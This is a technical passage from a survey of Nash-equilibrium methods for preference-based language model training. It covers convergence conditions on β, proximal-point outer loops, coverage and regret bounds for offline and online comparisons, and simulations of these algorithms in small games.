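- A4. After each step the algorithm may adjust the parameters, for example by clipping them, and this adjustment never increases the suboptimality.
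- A5. The gradient estimates have a small bias, and their noise has a variance proportional to M² divided by the batch size.

The theorem also requires βm ≥ G². With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), the suboptimality then shrinks by a constant factor per update until it reaches about 3ε_PL/(2m). With sampled votes, the step size decreases as 1/t, the batch size grows in proportion to t, and the bound holds with high probability.

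The condition βm ≥ G² arises because the opponent is a copy of the policy and changes with it. Let γ be the step size, g the gradient and S the suboptimality. A small step gains about γ‖g‖² against the old opponent, but it also changes the opponent and therefore the best response. The resulting loss can be up to γG‖g‖·√(S/(2β)). If we ignore ε_PL, A3 limits S to ‖g‖²/(2m), so the loss is at most γ‖g‖²·G/(2√(βm)). This is at most half the gain when βm ≥ G². Smaller steps do not improve the ratio of loss to gain because both are proportional to γ.

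The same drift explains the growing batches. On a fixed objective, noise enters the bound multiplied by γ², so shrinking the steps suppresses it. Here noise also enters multiplied by γ, and a constant batch size would leave an error that smaller steps can't remove. Tiapkin and colleagues regard this extra term as intrinsic to their setting. Nash-MD with exact tabular updates converges with one vote per response, so the term is not intrinsic to preference games in general. It arises from combining policy gradients with suboptimality as the measure of progress.

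Because the batches grow, T updates require on the order of T² comparisons. For a tabular policy on a single prompt, reaching a suboptimality of ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms. With many prompts and a parameterized policy, the clipping level M has to rise like 1/√ε to keep the bias small. The variance then grows like 1/ε, the number of updates like 1/ε², and the number of comparisons like 1/ε⁴. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second. The count returns to 1/ε² if the reference policy meets a stronger condition, that the average over prompts of 1/π_min is finite, where π_min is the probability of the least likely response. For 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000, that average is at least 10^1000.

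### How large β has to be

Tiapkin and colleagues state that the smallest permitted β depends on the probability of the rarest response under the reference policy. For a tabular policy on one prompt, a lower limit follows from the definitions. A1 has to hold for all parameter values, including those that split the probability between two responses, and this forces G² to be at least 1/2. Near equilibrium, A3 cannot hold with m greater than β/|Y|, because policy gradients barely move rare responses and at least one response has a probability of 1/|Y| or less. So βm ≥ G² implies

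β ≥ √(|Y|/2)

The threshold for β is 1.2 for rock-paper-scissors, 2 for eight responses and 22 for a thousand. At β = 22, the odds between any two responses under the Nash policy differ from those under the reference policy by less than 5%, so with a thousand responses the theorem covers only games in which there is almost nothing to learn.

The method may work for much smaller β than the condition allows. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition reflects a real instability or only the limits of their proof. A tabular policy converges without it when training starts close to equilibrium and takes small steps. The change in the scores is then approximately (−βS + SAS) times their current error, where A is the skew-symmetric matrix of margins and S is the symmetric covariance matrix that turns changes in scores into changes in probabilities. SAS is also skew-symmetric, so the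 game only rotates the error, and the penalty shrinks it for any β > 0. This calculation does not apply far from equilibrium. In simulations by Tiapkin and colleagues with small β, the suboptimality rises and falls during training, which is compatible with eventual convergence but not with their method of proof.

### The proximal-point outer loop

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the condition by adding a second penalty and training in outer rounds. In round k, both players are penalized with the usual strength β for leaving π_ref and with strength α for leaving π_k, the policy from the end of the previous round. (The paper writes α as β/η, where η is a proximal step size.) The two penalties combine into a single penalty of strength λ = β + α for leaving a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k. The inner problem is therefore a regularized preference game with λ in place of β, and α can be made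 large enough to satisfy the convergence condition.

The extra penalty does not change the destination. At π_k = π_β, staying put costs nothing extra, so π_β remains the solution. Unlike MPO and COMAL, the method never replaces π_ref, so the rounds converge to the regularized Nash policy:

KL(π_β ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2α))^(−k)·KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 2δ/β²

where δ measures how inexactly each round solves its game. Specifically, it bounds the squared spread of the remaining gradient across responses, which is zero at an exact solution. With β = 0.1, a floor of 0.1 nats requires δ = 0.0005. Self-play policy gradient controls a gradient with respect to parameters instead, so the combined theorem needs one more assumption, that a small gradient in the parameters implies a small gradient in the policy.

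The final theorem holds for any β up to 1 and requires the same order of comparisons as before, 1/ε² or 1/ε⁴. The number of outer rounds is constant up to logarithms as ε shrinks, but the constant now depends on the old condition on β. For a tabular policy, the inner games still need λ ≥ √(|Y|/2). With β = 0.1 and eight responses, α must be at least 1.9, and the bound takes 89 outer rounds to fall tenfold. With a thousand responses, it takes about 1,030. Replacing the restriction on β with a need for more rounds is a real improvement, because a developer can run more rounds but cannot choose β = 22 without giving up on learning.

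### What Nash Prox changes

Nash Prox is the version that Tiapkin and colleagues run on neural networks. It keeps two anchors, the fixed reference policy and a slowly moving target policy that stands in for π_k. Define

ℓ(y) = (β/λ)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + (α/λ)·log(π(y)/π_target(y))

Each update samples two responses from the current policy, obtains an estimate p of the probability that y wins, and takes one gradient step on

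(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (p − 1/2)/λ)²

Setting α to zero gives online IPO again, so in code the change is small.

Nash Prox departs from the theorem mainly in how it updates the target. The theorem's algorithm solves each inner game to a set accuracy and then copies the policy to the target. Nash Prox instead moves the target's weights a fraction κ of the way towards the current weights after every step, so about 1/κ steps correspond to one outer round. Averaging a tabular policy's scores in this way produces a geometric mixture of the policies, but averaging a deep network's weights has no such interpretation, as with the averaged opponent in Nash-EMA. The published loss and update also omit the clipping of A and the adjustment step of A4.

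Tiapkin and colleagues found it helpful to reduce κ over time as 1/(ct + 1), and they used c = 0.3 and α = 10β in their main simulation. If 1/κ steps count as one round, 1,000 steps amount to about 19 rounds, and the theorem's contraction factor would lower the KL divergence to about 40% of its initial value. Because κ shrinks, each round takes more steps than the last. Nash Prox may converge much faster than this, but no theorem covers it.

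### Whether a transformer meets the assumptions

Tiapkin and colleagues verify their assumptions for tabular policies on a single prompt and for a general class of policies that meets two conditions. First, the Fisher information matrix must be non-degenerate, which means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy by at least some minimum amount. Second, the class must be compatible, which means that the gradients of log π can be used to approximate how much better each response is than average.

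Transformers do not belong to the second class, because moving their parameters in some directions has no effect on the output. For example, doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves every output unchanged. The language-model experiments in the same paper also have this problem. They train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a product of two small matrices to each weight matrix, and doubling one of the small matrices while halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

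A network with many redundant parameters can still satisfy A3, because non-degeneracy is only a sufficient condition. But the other assumptions are not obviously true either. A1 and A2 require constants that hold for all parameter values. In a network that multiplies weights together, the policy's sensitivity to one weight grows with the size of the others, so such constants exist only if something keeps the weights bounded. A4 holds trivially if the algorithm makes no adjustment, but then A3 has to hold everywhere, and it fails even for tabular policies once a probability gets close to zero. Nobody has constructed a suitable adjustment for a transformer.

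A3 is the most important assumption and the hardest to test. The gradient is easy to measure, but testing the policy against particular opponents gives only a lower bound on its suboptimality, as with the duality gap. If training stalls with a small gradient and someone then finds an opponent with a clear advantage in the regularized game, m must be small or ε_PL large. Developers could run this test on existing models. It could show that the theorem's guarantee is vacuous for them, but it could never confirm A3.

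## Theorems on sample size and coverage

The tabular theorems that allow noise still need votes on every possible response, but real training collects votes only on responses that some model wrote. A response missing from the comparisons may beat the policy every time, and collecting more votes on other responses will not reveal this.

Most of the earlier theorems are about how many updates it takes to compute the equilibrium of a known game. Learning the game is a separate problem, and the relevant measure there is how many comparisons are needed.

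### Covering one policy and covering its opponents

Suppose a developer has n comparisons, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference policy π_ref, and cannot collect more. A common measure of how well these data cover a policy π is its coverage coefficient, the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y. For a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's probability under π_ref, which is also the average number of samples from π_ref it takes to see the response once.

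When preferences come from a single reward, the data only have to cover one good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for χPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. To match a given policy, χPO needs good coverage of only that policy. It is pessimistic, meaning that it gives little probability to responses that the data barely cover. It can therefore miss an excellent response, but the trained policy is still about as good as the best policy that the data cover.

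In a game, pessimism of this kind is not enough, because an opponent can play the responses that the policy avoids. To establish that nothing beats a Nash policy π*, the data must compare its responses with everything an opponent might play. Cui and Du (2022) introduced a coefficient for this in their work on zero-sum games with several steps, called unilateral concentrability:

C_uni = max over π, y and y′ of π(y)·π*(y′) / (π_ref(y)·π_ref(y′))

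In rock-paper-scissors with the lopsided reference policy (60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors), the coverage coefficient of the uniform Nash policy π* is about 1.7. C_uni, which is defined over pairs of policies that include π*, is about 8.3. A coefficient defined over all pairs of policies would be 25.

### What no algorithm can learn from a fixed dataset

Two small games show why covering π* alone is not enough. Each has three responses, and the reference policy plays y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/2 each and never plays y₃.

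| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ beats y₂ | 50% | 50% |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 75% | 0% |
| y₂ beats y₃ | 0% | 75% |
| A Nash policy | Always y₁ | Always y₂ |

Both Nash policies have a coverage coefficient of 2. But the dataset contains only comparisons between y₁ and y₂, and each response wins half of them in both games, so more data of this kind would not show which game is the true one. If a developer guesses y₁ and the true game is Game 2, y₁ loses every comparison with y₃. The best hedge is to play all three responses equally often, but some opponent still wins 58% of the time in either game, a duality gap of 1/6.

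If a single reward determined preferences, a tie between y₁ and y₂ would mean they had the same score, so y₃ would have to do equally well against both.

In Theorem 7.1, the general result, Huang and colleagues construct two preference games and a reference policy such that each game has a Nash policy with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For any dataset size and any algorithm, the expected gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the games. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, so this gap is 1/16 on the scale used here, and the best opponent wins at least 53% of the time. The result holds even if the algorithm knows that the true game is one of these two.

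Cui and Du had already proved similar results, but their examples are not symmetric between the players. Symmetry makes hedging easier. In the table above, if the 75% were 100%, playing y₁ and y₂ equally often would be an equilibrium of both games. If it were 50%, always playing y₃ would be an equilibrium of both.

### What a fixed dataset can guarantee

Huang and colleagues also prove a positive result for the algorithm Iterative χPO. It first fits a preference model to the n votes by least squares. It then runs a form of mirror descent against that model, using m further pairs of responses that need no votes, and outputs the average iterate. Each step is an ordinary regression problem, so the algorithm needs no separate procedure for solving games.

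The main change from INPO is that the penalty adds a χ² divergence to the KL divergence. The χ² divergence of π from π_ref is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² under π_ref, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. With β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets the odds of a response rise about 22,000-fold. With the mixed penalty, no probability can exceed 1 + 1/β = 11 times its reference value. A response that never appears in 1,000 comparisons probably has a reference probability below 0.1%. If the preference model wrongly rates it highly, the KL-penalized policy may produce it almost every time, while the mixed penalty keeps its probability near or below 1%.

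Up to constants, and if m is large, Theorem 7.2 bounds the gap in the original game by

[advantage lost by restricting opponents to a χ² divergence of at most C] + C·log(|Π||L|/δ)/√n

for every C ≥ 1. Here Π is the set of available policies, L the set of candidate preference functions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The theorem assumes that L contains the true preference function, that Π contains the exact result of every update, and that log-ratios and probability ratios to π_ref stay bounded.

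The first term is small if the data cover some opponent that does almost as well as the best one. This is a weaker requirement than a small C_uni, which depends on every opponent in Π, even weak ones. If Π included all policies over 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000, C_uni would be at least 10^1000.

The requirement is still demanding when the best opponent relies on a rare response. In the two-response example where y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time and has a reference probability of 1%, the best opponent has a χ² divergence of about 50. At a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 500,000. Huang and colleagues summarize the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε as C/ε², but the bound as stated requires C²/ε². A response 10,000 times rarer then takes 100 million times as many comparisons.

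*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier offline guarantee for the regularized game. According to Huang and colleagues, it requires a similar coverage assumption and a polynomial number of comparisons. Its algorithm keeps every preference model consistent with the data and optimizes the policy against the worst of them, which is computationally inefficient.

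### Collecting comparisons during training

A developer who can collect new votes is not limited to data from the reference policy. Theorems for this online setting bound regret, which here is roughly the sum of the regularized gaps over T rounds. Dividing regret by T gives the average gap.

The online algorithm of Ye and colleagues has √T regret, which Nan and colleagues describe as free of any factor exponential in 1/β. However, the algorithm has to estimate a full preference model and needs a minimax solver to find the equilibrium of the estimated game. Solving the game is relatively easy for a tabular policy, since mirror descent and EGPO converge at a linear rate when the regularized game is known. For a language model, each call to the solver would be a separate self-play training run.

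Logarithmic regret is possible because, with a penalty, the gap depends on the square of the estimation error. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove this for any strongly convex penalty, including KL, and Nan and colleagues adapt the argument to arbitrary preference functions. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated game, and π̃ its best opponent in the true game. The argument has three steps:

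1. In the estimated game π̃ has no advantage over π̂, so its advantage in the true game, which is half the gap, comes entirely from estimation error.
2. Every policy ties with itself in both games, so this error vanishes if π̃ = π̂. More generally, it is at most e·d, where d is the L1 distance between the two policies. The number e is the worst error in any response's win rate against a response of π̂, averaged over the responses of π̂.
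3. The KL penalty makes it costly for π̃ to differ from π̂, which gives gap ≥ β·d².

Combining these gives

regularized gap(π̂) ≤ 4e²/β

With β = 0.1 and an error e of one percentage point, the gap is at most 0.004. Without a penalty, the same argument gives a weaker bound of 2e, or 0.02. Squared estimation errors typically fall like 1/t after t votes, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like log T.

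Lee and colleagues turn this into a regret bound for preferences of a particular form. Each response has a vector φ of d known features, and

P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′))

where μ is a fixed increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r. This model can represent a cycle with only two active features. If rock, paper and scissors are three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a suitable Θ gives each one the same advantage over the next.

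The greedy sampling algorithm fits Θ to the votes so far, computes the Nash policy of the estimated game, and uses that policy to collect more votes, with no separate exploration. Its regret is of order d⁴·(log T)²/(β·C_min), up to logarithmic factors, where C_min > 0 comes from an assumption that the available responses cover the feature space. With d = 4,096 features, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, d⁴ is about 3×10¹⁴. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret depends on √r instead of d⁴, but grows like √T instead of (log T)².

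*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proved log T regret for greedy sampling. Nan and colleagues point out that with a KL penalty, both greedy sampling results still contain a factor exponential in 1/β. Such a factor is natural because a regularized Nash policy is only guaranteed to give each response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. Greedy sampling therefore eventually tries everything the reference policy can produce, but it may take about e^(1/β) times as long as sampling from π_ref.

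### How INPO can miss the best response

INPO needs neither a preference model nor a minimax solver, and it samples from a policy that changes every round. One might hope that this movement provides enough exploration. Proposition 3.2 of Nan and colleagues shows that it need not. They construct the following game, with one prompt and three responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
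|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ε | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 1 − 2ε | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| C | ε | 50% | 0% | 50% |

No response beats A, but the reference policy almost always produces B. How rare A and C are depends on the penalty β through ε = e^(−1/(4β)), which is about 0.7% for β = 0.05 and one in 72 billion for β = 0.01. The construction requires β to be at most about 0.09.

In each round, INPO draws n pairs from the current policy, collects one vote per pair, and picks the candidate policy with the lowest loss. The candidates are the reference policy, the policies produced by a long sequence of exact mirror descent updates starting from it, and the regularized Nash policy. These include every policy INPO needs, so only the data can limit its performance.

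As long as every sampled response is B, every pair compares B with itself. INPO's loss depends on the policy only through the difference in log-probability between the two responses of a pair, which is zero when they are identical, so all policies have the same loss. The proof breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy, so the next round samples from the same distribution. A different tie-breaking rule could pick a better policy by luck, but gradient training that starts from the current policy would leave it unchanged, because a constant loss has zero gradient.

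One round draws 2n responses, each of which is A or C with probability 2ε. The chance of seeing either in a given round is at most 4nε, and over T + 1 rounds it is at most 4n(T+1)ε. So if

4n(T+1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β))

then with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO never leaves the reference policy. Halving β squares the exponential on the right.

Sampling from the current policy doesn't help because only votes change that policy, and A rarely appears in a comparison while its probability is low. An exact oracle removes the problem because it supplies A's win rate of almost 100% even though the policy almost never plays A. The first update then multiplies the odds of A against B by about e^(η/2). INPO's exact-oracle theorems are therefore consistent with its exponential lower bound.

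Sampling at a higher temperature helps only partly. At temperature 2, the probability of A rises from ε to about √ε, which halves the exponent, but the dependence is still exponential.

Nan and colleagues bound the remaining gap from below by 2β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*), where π* is the regularized Nash policy. They call this bound a constant because it does not depend on the number of rounds, but it shrinks slowly as β falls. The closed form for the regularized gap gives a stronger result. It shows that the reference policy's gap against unrestricted opponents is at least 1/2 − 2ε, so the gap approaches one half for small β. In the original game, the gap is 1 − 2ε because always playing A wins almost every comparison.

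### How ENPO finds missing responses

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the remedy in the same paper, trains a second policy, the explorer, solely to produce informative responses. Each round has three steps.

ENPO first draws pairs of responses, one from an earlier version of the main policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to a growing dataset. It then uses fresh votes to estimate the win rate of every response in that dataset against the current policy.

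Second, it fits the main policy to the mirror descent update on these data. The loss includes a term that rewards high probability on the current policy's recent samples, which keeps the new policy close to the current one. XPO, an exploration method for reward-based training, uses a similar term with the opposite sign to push the policy away from familiar responses. Nan and colleagues use the term for stability in a game and rely on the explorer for exploration.

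Third, ENPO chooses a new explorer by looking for a policy π̃ and an alternative policy π that maximize

[average of log(π_t/π) under the current policy − average of log(π_t/π) under π̃]² / (λ + disagreement between π_t and π on past pairs)

where π_t is the new main policy and λ is a positive constant. The numerator is large if π_t and the alternative disagree strongly about the responses that π̃ would produce. The denominator is large if the existing data could already settle that disagreement.

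In the three-response game, if the dataset contains only B, the denominator is λ for every alternative. The numerator is largest for an explorer that often plays A, because the reference policy and the later mirror descent policies differ most on A. The next batch is then very likely to contain A, however small ε is.

The resulting regret bound is of order √T and polynomial in 1/β. It assumes that the policy set is finite, that the set contains the mirror descent update of each member except close to equilibrium, and that log-ratios between policies are at most V/β for a constant V. The coverage condition differs from the offline one. Some distribution over pairs must cover every pair of policies in the set, but this distribution need not be π_ref or even known. The best achievable coverage coefficient is |Y|² if the set contains all policies over |Y| responses, and at most K² if it contains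 K policies. The exponential factor disappears because the bound no longer depends on how rare good responses are under the reference policy.

In round t, ENPO's dataset contains t(t+1) responses, and each needs t fresh votes, so the round takes about t³ votes. Ten rounds take 3,410 votes and a hundred rounds about 26 million. Over T rounds, the average gap falls like 1/√T and the total number of votes grows like T⁴, so making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many votes. Nan and colleagues say that better sampling might reduce the batch sizes, which they did not try to optimize.

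The constants are also very large. For β = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound on average regret falls below 1/2 only after more than 10¹³ rounds, even with the smallest values the theorem allows for its other constants. Until then the bound is vacuous, because no opponent's payoff exceeds 1/2 by more than 1/2 even against the untrained reference policy. The result shows that the exponential factor can be avoided as β shrinks, but it does not give a usable sample size.

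The search for an explorer is also a computational obstacle, because it has to find the exact best pair of policies. This is possible in principle with a finite list of policies, but no known method guarantees it for a neural network. In their language-model experiments, Nan and colleagues replace the search with a surrogate that needs less computation, and the theorem does not cover that version.

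### Logarithmic regret without the exponential factor

The same paper gives a second algorithm, BENPO, which needs only one vote per round but much more computation. Each round, it fits a preference model to all votes so far by maximum likelihood, computes the regularized Nash policy of the estimated game, and draws one response y from that policy. It then searches all possible responses for the one whose comparison with y is most uncertain, meaning that candidate preference models give different predictions for it and past votes do not settle which is right. It requests a vote on this pair.

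BENPO chooses the second response directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a policy to produce that response. In the three-response game, it would compare B with A or C almost immediately if the candidate models disagreed about those comparisons.

The sum of the regularized gaps is at most of order d_P·log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β, where 𝒫 is a finite set of candidate preference models that contains the true one, and d_P measures how many comparisons can still be surprising after the earlier ones. With 1,000 candidate models, d_P = 10, β = 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 5%, the proof's constants guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 after about 790,000 votes. This bound is far better than ENPO's, but achieving it requires a minimax solver and a search over every possible text.

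The table below compares the online results, leaving out logarithmic factors in the √T bounds.

| Algorithm | Regret after T rounds | Needs a minimax solver | Factor exponential in 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues | √T | Yes | No |
| Greedy sampling, general preferences | log T | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy sampling, bilinear preferences | (log T)² | Yes | Yes |
| INPO, worst case | Proportional to T until about e^(1/(4β)) samples | No | Yes |
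| ENPO | √T | No, but needs an exact policy search | No |
| BENPO | log T | Yes | No |

### What the lower bound means for ordinary prompts

The lower bound for INPO is much narrower than the offline impossibility theorem. The offline theorem holds for every algorithm, because the data lack the necessary information. The INPO bound results from how INPO chooses comparisons. In the INPO example, a developer could find the answer by comparing all three responses a few times.

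The exponential also comes from choosing a new game for each value of β. For a given prompt, the reference model determines how rare the better answers are, and lowering β does not make them harder to find. If the reference model gives a better kind of answer 1% of the time, 300 samples include it with probability about 95%, whatever β is. But a smaller β lets rarer responses become common at equilibrium, so the theorem has to cover games in which the decisive response is extremely rare.

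The proposition does not establish how often real prompts resemble the example, which is an empirical question. An instruction-tuned model probably produces a fairly good answer to most everyday requests within a few samples. The example seems more relevant to a difficult proof or an unusual programming task, where a correct solution may be very rare and clearly better than the alternatives. If only one prompt in twenty is like this, those prompts add at most 0.05 to the average gap in the original game, even if training achieves nothing on them.

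Unlike the example, neural networks also share parameters across prompts. A model that learns to check its work on easier problems may start doing so on a hard one, even if none of its sampled answers to the hard one were correct. This generalization could provide the exploration that INPO lacks, but it could equally spread a bad habit. None of the theorems above models it.

When the problem occurs, self-play data will not show it. In the three-response game, every comparison is between B and B, so the policy wins half of them, as it would at equilibrium. To detect the failure, a developer needs responses from another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert.

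## Simulations in small games

In a game with ten responses, a program can check every possible opponent and so compute the duality gap of any policy exactly. This makes small games the most direct test of the theorems. Four studies cover most of the methods discussed so far:

| Study | Game | Responses | Policy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (EGPO) | Independent random win rates | 10 or 100 | Tabular with 10, neural with 100 | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
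| Liu and colleagues (COMAL) | One fixed cycle | 3 | Tabular | 0.1 for INPO and COMAL |
| Chen and colleagues (OMWU) | Random games, mostly built to have a full-support Nash policy | 10 or 100 | Tabular with 10, neural with 100 | 0.001 for regularized methods |
| Tiapkin and colleagues (Nash Prox) | A different random game for each context | A fixed set shared by all contexts | Neural | Nash Prox adds a second penalty of 10β |

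### Exact updates in the regularized game

Zhou and colleagues drew each win rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave the reference policy random scores. With exact win rates and a tabular policy, EGPO's regularized gap follows a straight line on a log scale, as its linear-rate theorem predicts.

The runs also test the theorem's step-size limit, which is about 0.047 for ten responses. The figure captions list η as 0.0002, 0.02 and 0.1 for β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If these were the theorem's η, the first run would take 11.5 million updates to reduce KL divergence tenfold, so the captions probably give the optimizer's learning rate, ηβ|Y|/4. In that case, η was 0.08, 0.8 and 0.4, and reducing KL divergence tenfold takes about 28,800, 287 and 56 updates. On either reading, the run with β = 0.1 exceeds the published limit and still converges linearly, which is consistent with the looser condition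 η ≤ 1/(1+β) derived earlier.

At larger β in the same runs, plain mirror descent performs about as well as EGPO, as the theorem on magnetic mirror descent predicts for small enough steps. Where their curves nearly coincide, mirror descent uses half as many win-rate evaluations.

EGPO's advantage is largest at β = 0.01. Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that β = 0.01 is closest to the original game, but β = 0.001 is closer still. The step sizes seem a better explanation. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, the converted values of η would change mirror descent's KL divergence as follows near equilibrium:

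| β | η | Change per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −6.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | +3.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | +0.04% |

Mirror descent is unstable in the last two rows, but at β = 0.001 it drifts so slowly that the drift would be barely visible in a plot. The same pattern probably holds in the random games, though their constants differ.

Nash-MD converges linearly at first and then levels off at a higher gap. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm the constant-step theorem by Munos and colleagues, but they simulate a different algorithm. In the theorem, the opponent mixes in the reference policy with weight ηβ, so smaller steps bring the limit closer to the regularized Nash policy. The simulation fixes this weight at 0.125, which causes an error that smaller steps cannot remove. Solving for the resting point shows that the opponent settles at the Nash policy for a penalty of β/0.875 instead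 of β, and the trained policy settles at the best response to that opponent.

Two policy-gradient methods did worse. The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only when β was large. Online IPO with both responses drawn from the current policy, which is the self-play policy gradient, did not converge linearly even with exact win rates. The convergence theorem for online IPO doesn't cover these runs, since with ten responses it requires β of at least 2.2.

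### Reaching the original game

Liu and colleagues use a cycle in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The only Nash policy plays a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every method starts from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and uses η = 0.3.

Mirror descent without a penalty spirals outwards, as do SPPO and iterative IPO, which approximate the same update. Near the Nash policy, the KL divergence grows by about 0.4% per update. Once one response has almost zero probability, the gap cannot fall below about 0.22. Iterative DPO, which repeats direct preference optimization, a method that assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, also cycles. It jumps between policies that each almost always give a single response.

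INPO converges, but to the regularized Nash policy. Solving the equilibrium equation gives a policy of about 27.5% a, 28.0% b and 44.5% c. Always playing c beats this policy 52.9% of the time, a gap of 0.059. The step size of 0.3 is above the limit of 0.196 in Liu and colleagues' own theorem for the regularized game, but below the limit of 0.385 in Sokota and colleagues' theorem.

COMAL runs 200 rounds of 25 updates each and moves the reference policy after each round. Its gap falls to roughly 10⁻¹¹ over these 5,000 updates. The theorem does not cover this result, because it allows only very small errors in solving each round's game, and 25 updates leave much larger ones. In a linear approximation near equilibrium, 25 updates remove only about three quarters of the KL divergence from that round's target.

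Under the same approximation, exact solutions would reduce the divergence from the original Nash policy by 81% per round, while 25 updates reduce it by 23%. With about ten updates per round, the divergence stops shrinking, and with fewer it grows. COMAL can therefore work with quite rough solutions, but not with arbitrarily rough ones. The threshold of about ten updates depends on the game and the step size.

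Chen and colleagues test OMWU, which needs no penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, when OMWU starts close to always playing rock, its progress per update first oscillates and then decays almost linearly. These are the burn-in and convergence phases of their theorem. In the ten-response games, they report a linear rate for every matrix, and a faster rate when the margins respond more strongly to deviations from equilibrium.

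These games provide little evidence about whether a full-support Nash policy is a realistic assumption, because they are usually constructed to have one. The exception is a setting with no built-in equilibrium, where a game with ten responses almost surely has no full-support Nash policy. If "all matrices" includes such games, OMWU also converges where Chen and colleagues' theorem does not apply, as expected from Wei and colleagues' earlier theorem for unique Nash policies.

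The selected learning rate for OMWU was 9, which corresponds to η = 3.6. The theorem requires η below 1 when margins are at most 1/2. Its step-size condition therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in these games.

The regularized methods level off at a gap that depends on β. With β = 0.001, ten responses and a uniform reference policy, this gap is at most 2β·log|Y|, or 0.0046, so the best opponent of the regularized Nash policy wins at most 50.23% of the time. OMWU's lead over a converged regularized method looks large on a log scale but amounts to less than a quarter of a percentage point in win rate.

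### Unfinished inner loops and sampled votes

The most informative comparison in Chen and colleagues' study is between OMWU and ONPO, which differ only in how they perform the update. In the simulation, OMWU takes single gradient steps with uniform weight on all pairs of responses, while ONPO takes at most ten gradient steps on each inner loss. OMWU converges, but ONPO does not. SPPO and MPO, which also use inner loops, fail to converge even after an extensive search over learning rates on 100 sampled games.

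ONPO's theorem cannot explain the failure, because with exact updates and a step size of 1/2, the average policy's gap in these games would be at most 10.2/T, or 0.01 after about 1,000 updates. The search instead selected η = 0.01, which is 360 times smaller than OMWU's converted step size, plausibly because larger steps set targets that ten gradient steps could not reach. Chen and colleagues also suspect that there were too few inner steps, but they consider adding more unacceptable because these methods already take 3 to 10 times as long to run. The inner losses also give rare responses little weight, so the comparison does not separate the effect of too few steps from the effect of uneven weighting.

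Zhou and colleagues also ran EGPO with sampled votes, using 100 samples per update. For the tabular policy with β = 0.01, they lowered the step size η given in the caption from 0.02 to 0.0002. Their published noise floor does not depend on η, so under that bound the reduction would only slow training. The sharper floor derived earlier is proportional to η, so it would fall by a factor of 100. Their choice suggests that small steps average out noise in practice. However, they discuss only the exact tabular runs, not the sampled or neural ones.

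### Neural policies

The neural tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues use a three-layer network with ten hidden units and 100 possible responses. There is no prompt, so the network receives random noise as input. OMWU still outperforms the other methods, although Chen and colleagues claim a linear rate only for tabular policies. The test is mild because the last layer has separate weights for each response, so the network can represent essentially any policy over the 100 responses. Shared parameters can distort an update, but there are no trade-offs between prompts.

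In the game used by Tiapkin and colleagues, each context is a random matrix that determines all the win rates, and one network has to respond well to every matrix. The preferences do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. Tiapkin and colleagues averaged the regularized suboptimality, which is half the regularized gap, over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox did best. EGPO's two-step correction did not stabilize training, and online DPO diverged. The suboptimality of every baseline rose and fell during training.

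EGPO's theorem assumes a tabular policy, so this result does not contradict it. The result shows that a method can lose its advantage when one network is used for many contexts. But this game also differs from the earlier ones in its preferences and training settings, so the comparison does not establish that shared parameters caused the instability. Nash Prox has two more settings to adjust than online IPO. Its success supports the idea of a slowly moving target, but not the theorem's contraction rate, which applies to a different algorithm.

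Tiapkin and colleagues go further and call the rising and falling suboptimality "a direct demonstration" that guarantees for the last policy need their condition on β. This does not follow, because the gap can rise even when the policy converges steadily. Take rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, exact win rates and a tabular policy that almost never plays scissors. Running mirror descent for 500 updates with η = 0.01 gives approximately:

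| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL from Nash policy | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.99% | 49.99% | 0.02% | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| After 500 updates | 12% | 86% | 1% | 1.1 | 0.66 |

Paper beats rock and becomes dominant before scissors is common enough to counter it. The gap rises by about three quarters while the KL divergence halves. Mirror descent converges linearly here, even though β is far below the 1.2 that the policy-gradient theorem requires.

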